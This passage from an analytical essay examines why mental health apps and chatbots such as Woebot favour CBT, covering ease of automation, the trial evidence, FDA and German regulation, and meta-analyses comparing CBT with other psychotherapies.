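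ELIZA fits the ease explanation very well, but it wasn't meant to treat anyone. Weizenbaum was studying how people and machines communicate, and *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he didn't intend it as a chatbot. He also copied only the habit of reflecting statements back, without the empathy that Rogers thought made therapy effective. So although ELIZA shows which kind of conversation was easiest to fake in 1966, it doesn't show which therapy a developer of the time would have chosen for patients.

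Half a century later, Woebot ran on a decision tree. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes the early version, which introduced itself to users as something like a "choose your own adventure self-help book". Each conversation began with questions about what was going on and how the user felt. Woebot then taught an idea from CBT through a short video or a word game. At some points users could type freely, and the program interpreted their words to choose the next branch. Its sympathetic replies were also scripted, such as "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes" for a lonely user.

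Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested Woebot for two weeks on 70 students. Those who used Woebot finished about 2.5 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than those who got an e-book about depression, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. The result for depression is shaky because 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The students' comments suggested that they cared more about how Woebot interacted with them than about what it taught, so CBT may not have been the main attraction.

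Woebot's creators gave both evidence and ease of automation as reasons for using CBT. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cited the trials of internet-delivered therapy and followed a published list of recommendations for mental health apps, which included using a CBT framework. They also thought conversational programs might be well suited to delivering "structured, manualized therapies". In a World Economic Forum article (2017), Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded the company, added that CBT deals with what is happening in someone's life now, so a user can chat about a recent argument with a friend instead of a childhood relationship with a parent. A decision tree can handle the first subject much more easily than the second.

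The change from a Rogerian ELIZA to a CBT Woebot seems to fit the ease explanation, but technology can't account for all of it. A branching script is, if anything, simpler to program than ELIZA's templates. A programmer in 1966 could have built a crude Woebot, but Beck and his coworkers didn't publish their guide to cognitive therapy for depression until 1979. The goals also differed, as Weizenbaum wanted to keep the conversation going, even if that meant hiding the program's misunderstandings, while Darcy's company wanted to lower depression scores.

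Language models have made a person-centered chatbot easier to build than it was for Weizenbaum. Many models tend to validate what people tell them without a script, and Kim and colleagues got one to reflect feelings with one sentence in a prompt. Yet *CBT-LLM*, *MACBT*, *DMT-CBT* and many similar projects have used language models to deliver CBT, which suggests that CBT's popularity didn't depend on how hard the alternatives were to build.

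Ease of building explains what software does when nobody chooses a therapy for it, but it doesn't explain developers' choices very well. The critics' other explanation, ease of scoring, still stands, because the CTRS is as convenient for grading a language model as it was for grading a human therapist, and most other therapies still have no equally familiar rating form.

### Well-tested therapies with few apps

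The prediction in the table for the evidence explanation is stricter than it looks. Imagine that CBT has 60 good trials, interpersonal therapy 25 and psychodynamic therapy 15, and that 20 companies are each about to build one app. If they spread themselves in proportion to the trials, they would build

CBT: 12

interpersonal therapy: 5

psychodynamic therapy: 3.

A company that cares about evidence will build its app around the best-tested therapy. It has no reason to make each therapy's share of the market match its share of the evidence. If 20 companies choose this way, the result is 20 CBT apps. The shortage of apps for other therapies could therefore arise even if every developer follows the evidence faithfully.

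It would be more damaging if developers passed over a well-tested method for a worse-tested one. The best example is the scarcity of exposure in anxiety apps. Exposure is one of the best-supported parts of CBT, but developers have often adopted the CBT label and left exposure out.

Interpersonal therapy has had a manual and trials for decades, and grief is one of the main problems it treats, so Peter would be a natural candidate. The therapy seldom appears in software on its own. In *Anatomy of a Woebot(R) (WB001)*, Darcy, Beaudette and colleagues (2023) describe Woebot Health's eight-week program for women with postpartum depression, which relied mainly on CBT and behavioral activation but added parts of interpersonal therapy to help women adjust to being a parent. At least some of interpersonal therapy can evidently be scripted, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why so few developers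 have tried.

Problem-solving therapy is less informative because ease of automation and evidence would both lead us to expect many apps for it. Patients define a problem, list possible solutions, pick one, try it and review how it went, which is about as easy to program as a thought record. The therapy has also been through many trials. Its own name rarely appears, but if developers sell it under the better-known name of CBT, that rarity supports neither explanation.

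Psychodynamic therapy is a better test because critics of automation often treat it as impossible to write down. Researchers have nevertheless turned it into therapist-guided internet programs. In Sweden, Mechler and colleagues (2022) compared one with internet CBT in adolescents with depression and found it non-inferior, meaning they could rule out that it was worse by more than a preset margin. David and colleagues' objection to equivalence trials applies here too, and because therapists guided both programs, it is hard to say how either would do alone. But the trial shows that researchers can specify a psychodynamic treatment well enough to deliver it over the internet and compare it fairly with CBT.

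If developers follow evidence, more psychodynamic programs should appear as trials like this one accumulate. A single trial from 2022 could hardly have changed the market yet, given how many trials CBT has.

The three explanations often apply at once. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, Jackson, Yeates and colleagues (2026) gave 105 adults with persistent ringing in the ears either a CBT chatbot made for tinnitus, Woebot, or a place on a waiting list. Both chatbots reduced anxiety and depression compared with waiting, but only the specialized one produced a clinically meaningful drop in distress about the tinnitus. They wrote that CBT has been shown to help people with tinnitus, that British guidelines recommend psychological support for those with lasting distress, and that software can deliver the same content to everyone, whereas the training of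 staff who give CBT in clinics varies widely. These reasons concern evidence, official guidance and standardization, and it is impossible to tell from one project which of them led to the choice of CBT.

### What regulators and payers ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it claims to treat a disorder. One class of device, defined in 21 CFR 882.5801, is the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". According to LegalFix's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, these devices are available only on prescription and supplement clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The maker must supply clinical data and describe "a validated model of behavioral therapy" for the disorder. The labeling rules, which FindLaw reproduces, also require a warning that the device is not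 meant as a standalone therapy.

The regulation doesn't mention CBT, but its term "behavioral therapy" easily covers CBT and hardly covers psychodynamic therapy. A new product can usually get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so each cleared CBT product makes clearance easier for the next. A company with a psychodynamic program would probably have to persuade FDA to create a new class, which takes longer and costs more.

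FDA has used different wording for other devices. For software that treats gut conditions, the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for treating symptoms of gastrointestinal conditions* requires only "a model of therapy", although the name of the class still includes the word "behavioral". The class for fibromyalgia includes Stanza, a program that delivers acceptance and commitment therapy. Innolitics' *Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device For The Treatment Of Fibromyalgia Symptoms* describes that therapy as a form of CBT, so Stanza, which looks like an exception, also counts as a CBT program.

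Trial requirements may favor structured therapy too. FDA official Pamela Scott said the agency typically uses double-blind randomized trials for digital mental health treatments without AI, according to the legal news service Law360. In such a trial, patients must not know whether they have the real treatment. A company testing thought records can give the comparison group a similar-looking app without them. A fake version of a sympathetic conversation is much harder to design, because one sympathetic enough to be convincing may also help people. Scott said the FDA was open to advice on how to blind a chatbot study.

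Payment rules can add to the advantage. In 2025, Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, began paying clinicians who supply digital mental health treatments, but it tied the billing codes to the behavioral therapy class. A clinic that supplied a psychodynamic program from outside that class could not use the codes.

But these rules are too recent to have caused the preference. FDA created the class in 2017, when it authorized reSET, a program for substance use disorders. Patients in the REEACT trial were using CBT programs years earlier in the UK, where FDA has no authority. The Medicare codes came after both app-store surveys that found CBT in most apps.

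Most mental health apps never go through FDA review. In its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the research institute Data & Society wrote that many chatbot developers present their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid the rules for medical devices. If approval rules were the main reason for choosing CBT, developers who avoid the rules should be less interested in it. Yet most of the chatbot apps that Lin and colleagues examined were described as using CBT. Such companies may still want the reputation CBT has gained from approved treatments and official guidelines, so the rules could influence them indirectly.

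England comes closest to fitting the approval explanation. NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for people with depression and anxiety, follows national guidelines. For human therapists, these include counseling, interpersonal therapy and brief psychodynamic therapy as well as CBT. For software, the guidelines in force during the REEACT trial recommended computerized CBT by name. Official advice therefore covered a wider range of therapies for human therapists than for software. However, the guideline writers could only recommend programs that existed and were supported by trials, and those were CBT programs.

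Germany is a better test because its rules do not name a therapy. Public insurers there must pay for apps on an official list when a doctor prescribes them. To keep an app on the list permanently, its maker has to show in a comparative study that it improves patients' health or care. The mental health apps on the list mostly use CBT, even though no rule requires it. The requirement for a comparative study may still favor treatments that are easy to test, so the critics' point about scoring may apply here too.

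### FDA policy in 2026 and the end of Woebot

As of September 29, 2026, the FDA had authorized 1,614 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI to treat a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from the app company Veisund. The mental health software the FDA does authorize is narrower. In July 2026, for example, it cleared Motivista, a prescription program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Motivista does not hold open conversations.

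FDA has been working out what to require of therapy chatbots since at least November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss them. FDA presented the case of a patient with major depression who kept refusing therapy but was willing to try a prescription device built on a language model. According to the regulatory news service RAPS, the panel hesitated to recommend the device for higher-risk patients, such as adolescents or people at risk of suicide, unless a clinician oversaw its use. The panel was also worried about a chatbot sold without a prescription. None of this was policy, and FDA included a disclaimer that its background paper was neither draft nor final guidance.

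In January 2026, FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions, according to Boubker in *Digital Health Policy*. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use any kind of generative AI, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Patients, health care providers and device makers sent hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. One idea under discussion is to judge devices by their "competency". Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes doubts among lawyers about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

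Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that in early September the government began letting makers of medical AI release it to patients first and prove its safety later. If therapy chatbots qualify, their makers could earn money while they collect evidence.

All this came too late for Woebot, which announced in April 2025 that it would retire its app on June 30. By then it had raised $124 million and reached about 1.5 million users, according to the blog post *Woebot (2017–2025)*. The FDA had given its postpartum program a breakthrough designation in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). That designation speeds up review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

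Darcy explained the decision to Mario Aguilar, a reporter for the health news site STAT. As Aguilar (2025) summarized it in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, she blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. This was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and it got worse afterward because FDA had not told developers how to test and validate products that use language models. Darcy also told STAT that AI was moving faster than FDA's ability to regulate it. She kept a team of nine to work on something new that would not involve FDA.

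This account of Woebot's failure comes from its founder, and regulation can't be the whole explanation. The same blog post notes that Wysa, another mental health chatbot, also received a breakthrough designation and stayed in business. A longer STAT story quoted in the post says that newer conversational AI hastened Woebot's end. People who could talk to ChatGPT about anything had less reason to work through a decision tree.

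Woebot's closure complicates the explanation based on approval rules. FDA's rules are written for products like Woebot, but its makers found them too expensive to follow. General assistants, which aren't sold as treatment, stayed on people's phones. Rules that favor CBT among authorized products can therefore reduce how much CBT people get overall. Suppose strict rules drive out a CBT app with a million users, and 600,000 of them turn to a general assistant that uses CBT techniques in one conversation out of five. The products left on FDA's list might all be CBT programs, but most of those 600,000 people would be getting sympathy and advice instead.

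### Which explanation survives

Approval rules are the weakest explanation of how the preference began. CBT software existed before the American rules, dominates among apps that avoid them, and leads in Germany, where no rule mentions it. Rules probably help sustain the preference by making a second CBT product cheaper to approve than the first product based on another therapy.

Ease of building explains ELIZA and the habits of language models, though in neither case did anyone choose a treatment for patients. It is a weaker explanation for the developers who did choose one, because they stayed with CBT after language models had made other styles of conversation easy to build.

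Of the three explanations, evidence best fits those developers' choices, though it doesn't explain the missing exposure exercises. But some of the evidence for CBT exists because the therapy is easy to write down, and funders used to insist on manuals. The critics are probably right that convenience shaped the result, but much of that influence came decades before anyone built a therapy chatbot. A company that picks CBT today may simply be following the evidence but still pass on a bias in how researchers collected it.

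This reading depends heavily on timing and on the reasons developers give, and developers have an obvious motive to mention evidence. An experiment could test it more directly. Researchers could show a few hundred developers pairs of unnamed therapies and ask which they would build. The descriptions would vary at random in three ways:

- whether the therapy has 5 trials or 50;
- whether complete session scripts exist;
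- whether FDA has already cleared a similar product.

If a set of scripts raised a therapy's chance of being picked by 25 percentage points and the extra trials raised it by only 10, ease of automation would matter more than evidence. Leaving out the therapies' names would also remove the effect of CBT's reputation, which a second version with the names restored could measure. Developers might still claim to care more about trials than they do when their own money is at stake.

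A change in FDA's rules would offer a test with real money. Say the agency starts to accept any validated therapy, and over the next five years the share of newly authorized products that use something other than CBT rises from 5% to 20%. Over the same period, the share among wellness apps, which the change does not affect, rises from 10% to 12%. The rules would then account for roughly

(20 − 5) − (12 − 10) = 13 percentage points.

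If both shares rose by the same amount, the cause would more likely be something that affects all developers, such as new trials or better models. The FDA has authorized so few therapy products that this comparison would take years. Germany's list could provide a similar test if its regulators ever named the therapies they prefer.

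## Whether specific techniques work better than other serious therapies

When developers choose CBT because it has the most trials, patients benefit from that choice only if CBT's techniques do something that other therapies don't. If serious therapies all work about equally well, the preference for CBT does little harm or good. Whether they work equally well seems to depend on the patient's problem.

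### The Dodo bird verdict

In 1936, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig pointed out that patients had recovered under psychoanalysis, Christian Science and an early relative of cognitive therapy. These treatments rested on contradictory theories, so he doubted that the theories explained the recoveries. He proposed that the treatments worked through what they had in common, such as the therapist's personality and a coherent explanation of the patient's troubles. His epigraph quoted the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who announces after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes.

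Rosenzweig had no trials to go on. In a doctoral thesis, *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, Sanders (2026) explains that Rosenzweig assumed equal results for the sake of argument. Lester Luborsky and two coworkers reported equal results as a finding in 1975, after counting the comparative studies that had found a significant difference and those that hadn't. They called this finding the Dodo bird verdict. Such counts are misleading when studies are small, and Sanders cites an estimate that studies in clinical psychology miss a small true effect about four times out of five. If CBT were slightly better than its rivals, about 16 of 20 such studies would find no significant difference, and a count would wrongly suggest that the therapies work equally well.

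Bruce Wampold and colleagues ran a more direct test in 1997, using only trials that compared bona fide therapies with each other. The average difference was at most about 0.19 standard deviations. Because they didn't sort the therapies into schools, they couldn't say which therapy's advantage should count as positive, so they gave each difference a plus or minus sign at random. They found that the results were no more spread out than chance would make them.

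The main criticism, as González-Blanch and Carral-Fernández (2017), in *¡ENJAULAD A DODO, POR FAVOR!* ("Cage the Dodo, Please!"), report it, is that 69% to 80% of the studies compared one form of CBT with another. Such comparisons can hide a difference between schools. Suppose that 75 comparisons out of 100 are between forms of CBT that work equally well, and that CBT beats another therapy by 0.4 in the other 25. The average difference is then

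(75 × 0 + 25 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.1.

Wampold's group answered that any differences were weak at most. They added an analogy: the Earth is not flat just because it isn't a perfect sphere. González-Blanch and Carral-Fernández observe that either side could use this analogy.

Wampold later developed the contextual model, the best-known theory of why the verdict might be true. As Cuijpers and colleagues describe it in their review of common factors, the patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. The relationship connects the patient with someone who cares. An explanation of the problem and a plan for dealing with it give the patient hope. The tasks of the therapy lead the patient to do healthy things, such as seeing friends again, whichever theory the tasks come from.

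The Dodo bird verdict doesn't make techniques irrelevant, though people often conclude that it does. Even in Wampold's model, a therapy without a method would have no tasks and not much of a plan. Nor does the verdict show that common factors cause the improvement, because, as Cuijpers and colleagues point out, different therapies could reach the same result by different routes. Depression affects thoughts, activity and relationships, and improving any one of them may improve the others. Peter might feel better because he questioned the thought that nobody wants him around, or because he talked about his brother and then felt able to call a friend.

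The verdict also covers only therapies that researchers have tested. González-Blanch and Carral-Fernández note that only a few of the several hundred psychotherapies have been through rigorous trials. Trials of trained counselors don't show that a warm conversation helps when the other party, whether a person or a program, has no training or method.

### CBT against the other schools

Sanders ran a new version of the test on 165 trials with 13,370 participants, published between 1980 and 2021. All the trials compared bona fide therapies for adults with a diagnosed disorder. Across all measures and times, CBT did better than the other schools by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.23). It did better than humanistic and experiential therapies by 0.16, interpersonal therapy by 0.17 and mixtures of several schools by 0.26. CBT also did better than psychodynamic therapy by 0.12, and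 EMDR did better than CBT by 0.18, but neither difference was statistically significant.

CBT's advantage varied with the type of questionnaire. At the end of therapy, CBT led by 0.19 on measures of the disorder under treatment, but by only 0.05 on general measures that don't cover particular symptoms. The selection argument implies such a gap, because CBT should look best on questionnaires that match its targets. But the interval for the general measures runs from −0.06 to 0.16, so the gap may be due to chance.

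Sanders also compared forms of CBT and found an average difference of 0.24. Since this is at least as large as the 0.15 between CBT and other schools, Sanders concludes that individual treatments differ but that schools of therapy don't explain the differences. If so, a developer should be more concerned with which form of CBT to use than with whether to choose CBT over another school.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks because the 0.24 is an average of absolute values. If one form of CBT beats another by 0.2 in one trial and loses by 0.2 in the next, the ordinary average is zero but the average absolute difference is 0.2. In trials with 65 people, the median size in the thesis, chance alone produces an average absolute difference of about 0.20 between two identical treatments. Sanders acknowledges that absolute values overstate the differences and treats them as an upper limit.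 The 0.15 for CBT against other schools isn't comparable because it is an ordinary average, in which chance differences mostly cancel out.

A separate test found that the results varied far more than chance should allow, contrary to Wampold's finding. But the reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.075 for a typical trial, which would require about 700 people, and the largest trial had 440. Averaging several questionnaires from the same patients as if they were independent could make the standard error too small. Sanders also rated 88% of the trials as having a high risk of bias.

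For depression, CBT works only slightly better than other psychotherapies, if at all. The meta-analysis *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment* (2023) pooled 409 trials with 52,702 patients. CBT outperformed control conditions such as waiting lists and usual care by an effect size of 0.79, but outperformed other psychotherapies by only 0.06 (confidence interval 0 to 0.12), and that difference was not significant in most of the sensitivity checks. Researchers have had ample opportunity to find an advantage, since CBT accounts for 52% of the research on therapy for depression, according to *Five decades of research on psychological treatments of depression*.

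### Counseling and CBT in the English health service

Most of the trials behind these averages are small. Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2021) report a much larger one, PRaCTICED, in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of person-centred experiential therapy vs. cognitive behavioural therapy*. Between 2014 and 2018 they recruited 510 adults with moderate or severe depression from the National Health Service's talking-therapy program in Sheffield, and randomly assigned 254 to person-centered experiential therapy and 256 to CBT, with up to 20 sessions of either. Person-centered experiential therapy developed from Carl Rogers's approach, but the counselor works more actively with the client's emotions. Of the therapies tested on this scale, it is probably the closest to Peter's hour with the counselor.

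The trial was designed to show non-inferiority. Barkham and colleagues decided beforehand that a difference of less than 2 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire would not matter clinically. Counseling would pass if the 95% interval six months after randomization excluded a 2-point advantage for CBT. In the results below, positive numbers favor CBT:

| Time and patients | Difference in PHQ-9 points | 95% interval |
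|---|---|---|
| 6 months, everyone with data | −0.35 | −1.53 to 0.84 |
| 6 months, patients who had 4 to 20 sessions | 0.27 | −1.08 to 1.62 |
| 12 months, everyone with data | 1.73 | 0.26 to 3.19 |
| 12 months, patients who had 4 to 20 sessions | 2.05 | 0.49 to 3.62 |

Counseling met the trial's criterion at six months, when both groups had improved by about 6 points to an average of around 13, which still counts as moderate depression. At 12 months, CBT was ahead by 0.27 standard deviations. If half the patients in counseling had recovered by then, a difference of that size would mean about 11 more recoveries per 100 patients with CBT. Among patients who had at least four sessions, CBT's advantage appeared only in those whose depression had been severe.

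At six months, many patients had been in treatment for only about three months, because they waited 12 to 13 weeks on average between screening and their first session. Scores from each patient's last session aren't affected by this delay, and they also showed no significant difference.

The 12-month result was a secondary outcome, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison at six months. It is still hard to dismiss, because the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) paid for the trial, so the researchers had no obvious motive to favor CBT. BACP's *Person centred experiential therapy is as effective as CBT* announced the findings, but its title fits only the six-month result, not the 12-month one.

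PRaCTICED also excluded patients who strongly preferred one of the treatments. These patients matter to the argument about software, but the trial can't show what happens when someone who badly wants to talk gets CBT. Therapists in both groups used treatment manuals, so the trial also can't show whether using a manual makes a difference. It does show that counselors who follow a manual for a relational therapy can match CBT at six months.

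Ordinary clinical records show a similar pattern. Saxon, Broglia and colleagues (2024), in *Variability in treatment effects in an English national dataset of psychological therapies*, analyzed 11,116 patients with depression across England. CBT had an overall advantage of 0.14 over counseling, but the two did not differ significantly for people with moderate depression. Among patients with worse symptoms, counseling did slightly better for those who stopped after five or six sessions, although that difference was unreliable. CBT did better for those who stayed longer, and its lead was largest, at 0.30, for moderately severe depression after more than ten sessions.

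These patients chose or were steered into their therapy, and they influenced when it ended. Someone who recovers quickly may stop after four sessions, as may someone who finds the therapy useless. If the first kind of patient is more common in one therapy and the second kind in the other, the crossover could appear without any difference in how the therapies work. PRaCTICED used random assignment and also found CBT ahead later on, which makes a real long-term advantage more believable. But the average patient in the English service attends about seven sessions, so many leave before the point where CBT pulled ahead.

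### Putting the numbers on one scale

Supporters of common factors usually report correlations or shares of variance, while trials of competing therapies report differences in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, this formula converts a difference *d* into a correlation *r*:

r = d / √(d² + 4).

A difference of 0.2 gives 0.2 / √4.04, or about 0.10. Squaring that gives 0.01, so the choice between the two therapies accounts for 1% of the variation in outcomes.

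The alliance between therapist and patient looks far more important than specific techniques. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found that the alliance correlated with patients' outcomes at about 0.28. The correlation was nearly the same for internet-based therapy, and only 2% of the studies found a negative one. Differences between therapists also seem to matter more than the choice of therapy. In a 2013 review, Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel attributed about 5% of the variation in outcomes to these differences.

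| What varies | d | r | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT or a control condition, for depression | 0.79 | 0.37 | 13.5% |
| CBT or another therapy, for depression | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| One therapy or another that is better by 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Quality of the alliance | 0.58 | 0.28 | 7.8% |
| Which therapist the patient sees | 0.46 | 0.22 | 5% |

The share of variance that something explains depends on how much it varies among the people in a study, as well as on its effect on them. Suppose a technique improves outcomes by a full standard deviation. If half the patients in a study get it, it explains 20% of the variation. If 98% get it, it explains only 2%, although it helps each person just as much. A comparison of two good therapies is a bit like the second study, because every patient gets a technique that works. The shares of variance for depression therefore don't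 show that the alliance matters about 80 times as much as the choice of therapy.

The same caution applies to therapists. PRaCTICED found that differences between therapists explained only 0.2% of the variation. Therapists may still matter, because training and monitoring could have made the ones in the trial similar. The estimate was also very imprecise, with an interval from 0 to 28%.

A small share of variance can also matter to patients. If half of them recover with the weaker therapy, one that is better by 0.2 adds about eight recoveries per 100 patients. In a national service that treats hundreds of thousands of people, thousands more would recover.

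### Whether the alliance causes recovery

The figures for competing therapies come from random assignment, but the figure for the alliance doesn't, because researchers can't randomly assign patients to like their therapist. If Peter's mood lifts after two sessions, he will probably think better of his counselor, in which case the improvement will have caused the alliance. He may also get along with people easily, which could help him bond with a counselor and also help him recover through his friends' support.

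Researchers have tried to settle this by measuring alliance and symptoms repeatedly. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) reanalyzed individual patients' data and found that, over the first seven sessions, a better alliance was associated with fewer symptoms later, and fewer symptoms with a better alliance later, as summarized in *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*. The same summary cites a finding that therapists who form better alliances on average get better results, and that this matters more than differences in alliance among a therapist's own patients. Both findings fit the idea that the alliance helps. Alliance measured early, before most of the improvement, predicts about 5% of the variation in outcomes, somewhat less than the 7.8% in the table.

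Even a correct time order leaves room for a third cause. Cuijpers and colleagues set out what it would take to show that some part of therapy causes recovery:

- the part changes before the symptoms do;
- more of it brings more improvement;
- nothing else explains both changes;
- experiments that alter it also alter the outcome;
- a plausible theory explains how it works.

They found that no common or specific factor met all these conditions. They mention an experiment that could help, in which some therapists would deliberately strengthen the alliance during treatment while others kept it steady. Withholding effort from patients would raise ethical problems, though perhaps these could be solved.

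The case for CBT's own mechanism has the same weakness. Peter's thought record is supposed to help by changing how he thinks, so CBT should change depressed people's thinking more than other treatments do. Cuijpers and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 26 studies that tested this. CBT did reduce dysfunctional thinking, but in most comparisons other psychotherapies and antidepressants reduced it just as much. Dysfunctional thinking may therefore be a symptom that fades with the rest of the depression. It is also possible that changed thinking cures depression and that several treatments can produce it.

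In a 1992 pie chart that many therapists know, Michael Lambert attributed 30% of improvement to common factors and 15% to techniques. Cuijpers and colleagues explain that these numbers were rough impressions from the literature and that no data support them. A later meta-analysis of supportive counseling attributed about 50% to common factors and 17% to techniques, but many of its trials had a high risk of bias, and its results depended heavily on which therapy the researchers believed in.

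The division between common factors and specific techniques may be a mistake. *Almost 90 Years of Common Factors* (2025) argues that a common factor becomes a specific technique when a therapist deliberately works on it. If Peter's counselor notices that he has gone quiet and asks whether something she said bothered him, she is using a technique to repair the alliance.

### Conditions where technique seems to matter

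Depression accounts for most of the research on common factors, and it may be the condition where the choice of therapy matters least. Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses of direct comparisons for other disorders as well. Positive numbers favor the first therapy named:

| Condition | Comparison | Number of comparisons | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT or supportive therapy | 16 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
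| Anxiety disorders | CBT or other therapies | 13 | 0.14 (−0.08 to 0.35) |
| Psychotic disorders | CBT or other therapies | 22 | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| Eating disorders | CBT or other therapies | 11 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) |
| PTSD | Trauma-focused CBT or other therapies | 10 | 0.48 (0.14 to 0.83) |
| PTSD | CBT or EMDR | 11 | −0.43 (−0.86 to −0.01) |

The PTSD results favor techniques that make patients face the traumatic memory. The two therapies with the best results, trauma-focused CBT and EMDR, both do this, unlike ordinary supportive counseling, and both follow a protocol. EMDR's lead over CBT is uncertain because results varied widely between trials.

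The figure for anxiety disorders, which appears to support the Dodo bird verdict, averages over very different problems and over forms of CBT with and without exposure. For specific phobias, a 2008 meta-analysis by Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues found that exposure, such as having a person who fears dogs spend time near one, worked better than both placebo treatments and active treatments without exposure.

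The choice of technique can make a large difference in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The standard technique is exposure with response prevention, in which a patient might touch a door handle and then not wash. In 2008, Helen Blair Simpson and colleagues published a trial with patients who still had symptoms despite medication. Some learned exposure with response prevention and others learned stress management, with the same number of sessions. About three-quarters of the exposure group improved by at least 25%, compared with about a fifth of the other group. Both groups had therapist time, attention and a structured program, so these can't explain a gap that large.

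A proponent of common factors would reply that stress management is not a bona fide treatment for OCD, since few specialists would recommend it. That may be right, and patients could have sensed that their therapists expected little from it. But if researchers call a therapy bona fide only when it works as well as the best treatment, no result could count against the Dodo bird verdict. Cuijpers and colleagues note that this defense also fails for EMDR and CBT in PTSD, because both are clearly bona fide.

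The other standard defense is that results are skewed by allegiance, the researchers' belief in one of the therapies they are comparing. Across 29 meta-analyses, allegiance correlated 0.26 with the results, equivalent to a difference of 0.54, which is larger than any in the table. Sanders found a much weaker link in newer data, and the reason is unclear. Allegiance could plausibly account for a lead of 0.1 or 0.2, but it would have to be extreme to produce the gap in the OCD trial.

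CBT for insomnia is another strong case for technique. It includes spending less time in bed, so that sleep becomes deeper and more regular, and getting up when unable to sleep. In 2024, Yuki Furukawa and colleagues pooled 241 trials to estimate what each part contributes. These two techniques helped, as did changing beliefs about sleep. General advice about sleep habits made almost no difference, and relaxation may have been counterproductive. If the treatment worked mainly through attention and hope, the parts should have helped about equally.

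Therapies that demand more of patients can also lose more of them. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults*, dropout from CBT ranged from 8% for specific phobias to 24% for PTSD. PTSD patients were 1.72 times as likely to drop out of CBT as out of the control conditions, according to the National Elf Service commentary. The commentary adds that CBT's effect on OCD was no longer significant when trials with a high risk of bias were excluded, so even the evidence for OCD is less solid than specialists tend to assume.

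### Trials that remove or add a part

The cleanest way to test a technique is to compare the same therapy with and without it. In a dismantling trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a full therapy or to that therapy with one component removed. In an additive trial, they assign patients to an existing therapy or to that therapy with a component added. Both groups get a therapist, an explanation and a plan, so any difference in outcomes should come from the component.

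Cuijpers and colleagues review three meta-analyses of trials that add or remove a component of a therapy. The first covered 27 studies and found no significant effect of the components. The second covered 66 and found that removing a component made no significant difference, but adding one had a small benefit. The third covered 16 studies of depression and found that full treatments did better than reduced ones, with an effect size of 0.21.

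Nearly all the trials were too small to detect the effects they tested. In the depression analysis, most comparisons had less than a tenth of the participants needed to detect the effect of a component, and only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias. The one study that was large enough added emotion regulation training to CBT, and the training helped. Trials that compare whole therapies are also too small. Detecting a difference of 0.24, roughly the smallest that depressed patients would notice, takes 548 people, but the average trial of CBT against another therapy for depression had 52.

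Pooling also hides which components matter, because it averages the effects of important components with those of unimportant ones. In depression, behavioral activation, or planning rewarding activities, seems to be the component that matters. Three studies found that adding it to therapy focused on thoughts improved the results.

Behavioral activation may even be enough on its own. In *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016) compared it with full CBT in a large trial and found it non-inferior. National Elf Service's *Behavioural activation not inferior to CBT for depression* points out that mental health workers with no professional training in psychotherapy can deliver it. If the trial's result holds for software, an app could drop the thought record and just help Peter plan a walk with a friend,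 which would be even easier to program.

### With and without a manual

A therapist can use a technique such as exposure without following a manual, deciding for each patient what to do and when. So evidence that exposure works is not automatically evidence that protocols work. Testing a manual requires comparing the same kind of therapy with and without one.

Truijens and colleagues reviewed the available research in *To manualize, or not to manualize* and concluded that it doesn't show manualized treatment to be more effective than treatment without a manual. They accept manuals as research tools but see no reason to promote them as better for ordinary practice. Few studies have compared the two directly, so the research could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Whether therapists who follow a manual more closely get better results is a separate question.

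The clearest evidence for standardization comes from phobias. In 1992, Dietmar Schulte and colleagues in Germany randomly assigned 120 people with phobias to standard exposure, a treatment their therapist had tailored to them, or a treatment tailored to another patient. The researchers expected tailoring to help, but the standard treatment did best. Therapists who were free to choose could use less exposure, so the result may show only that exposure is hard to improve on. That is still a reason to use a protocol, because therapists with more discretion can persuade themselves to skip the exposure that patients dread.

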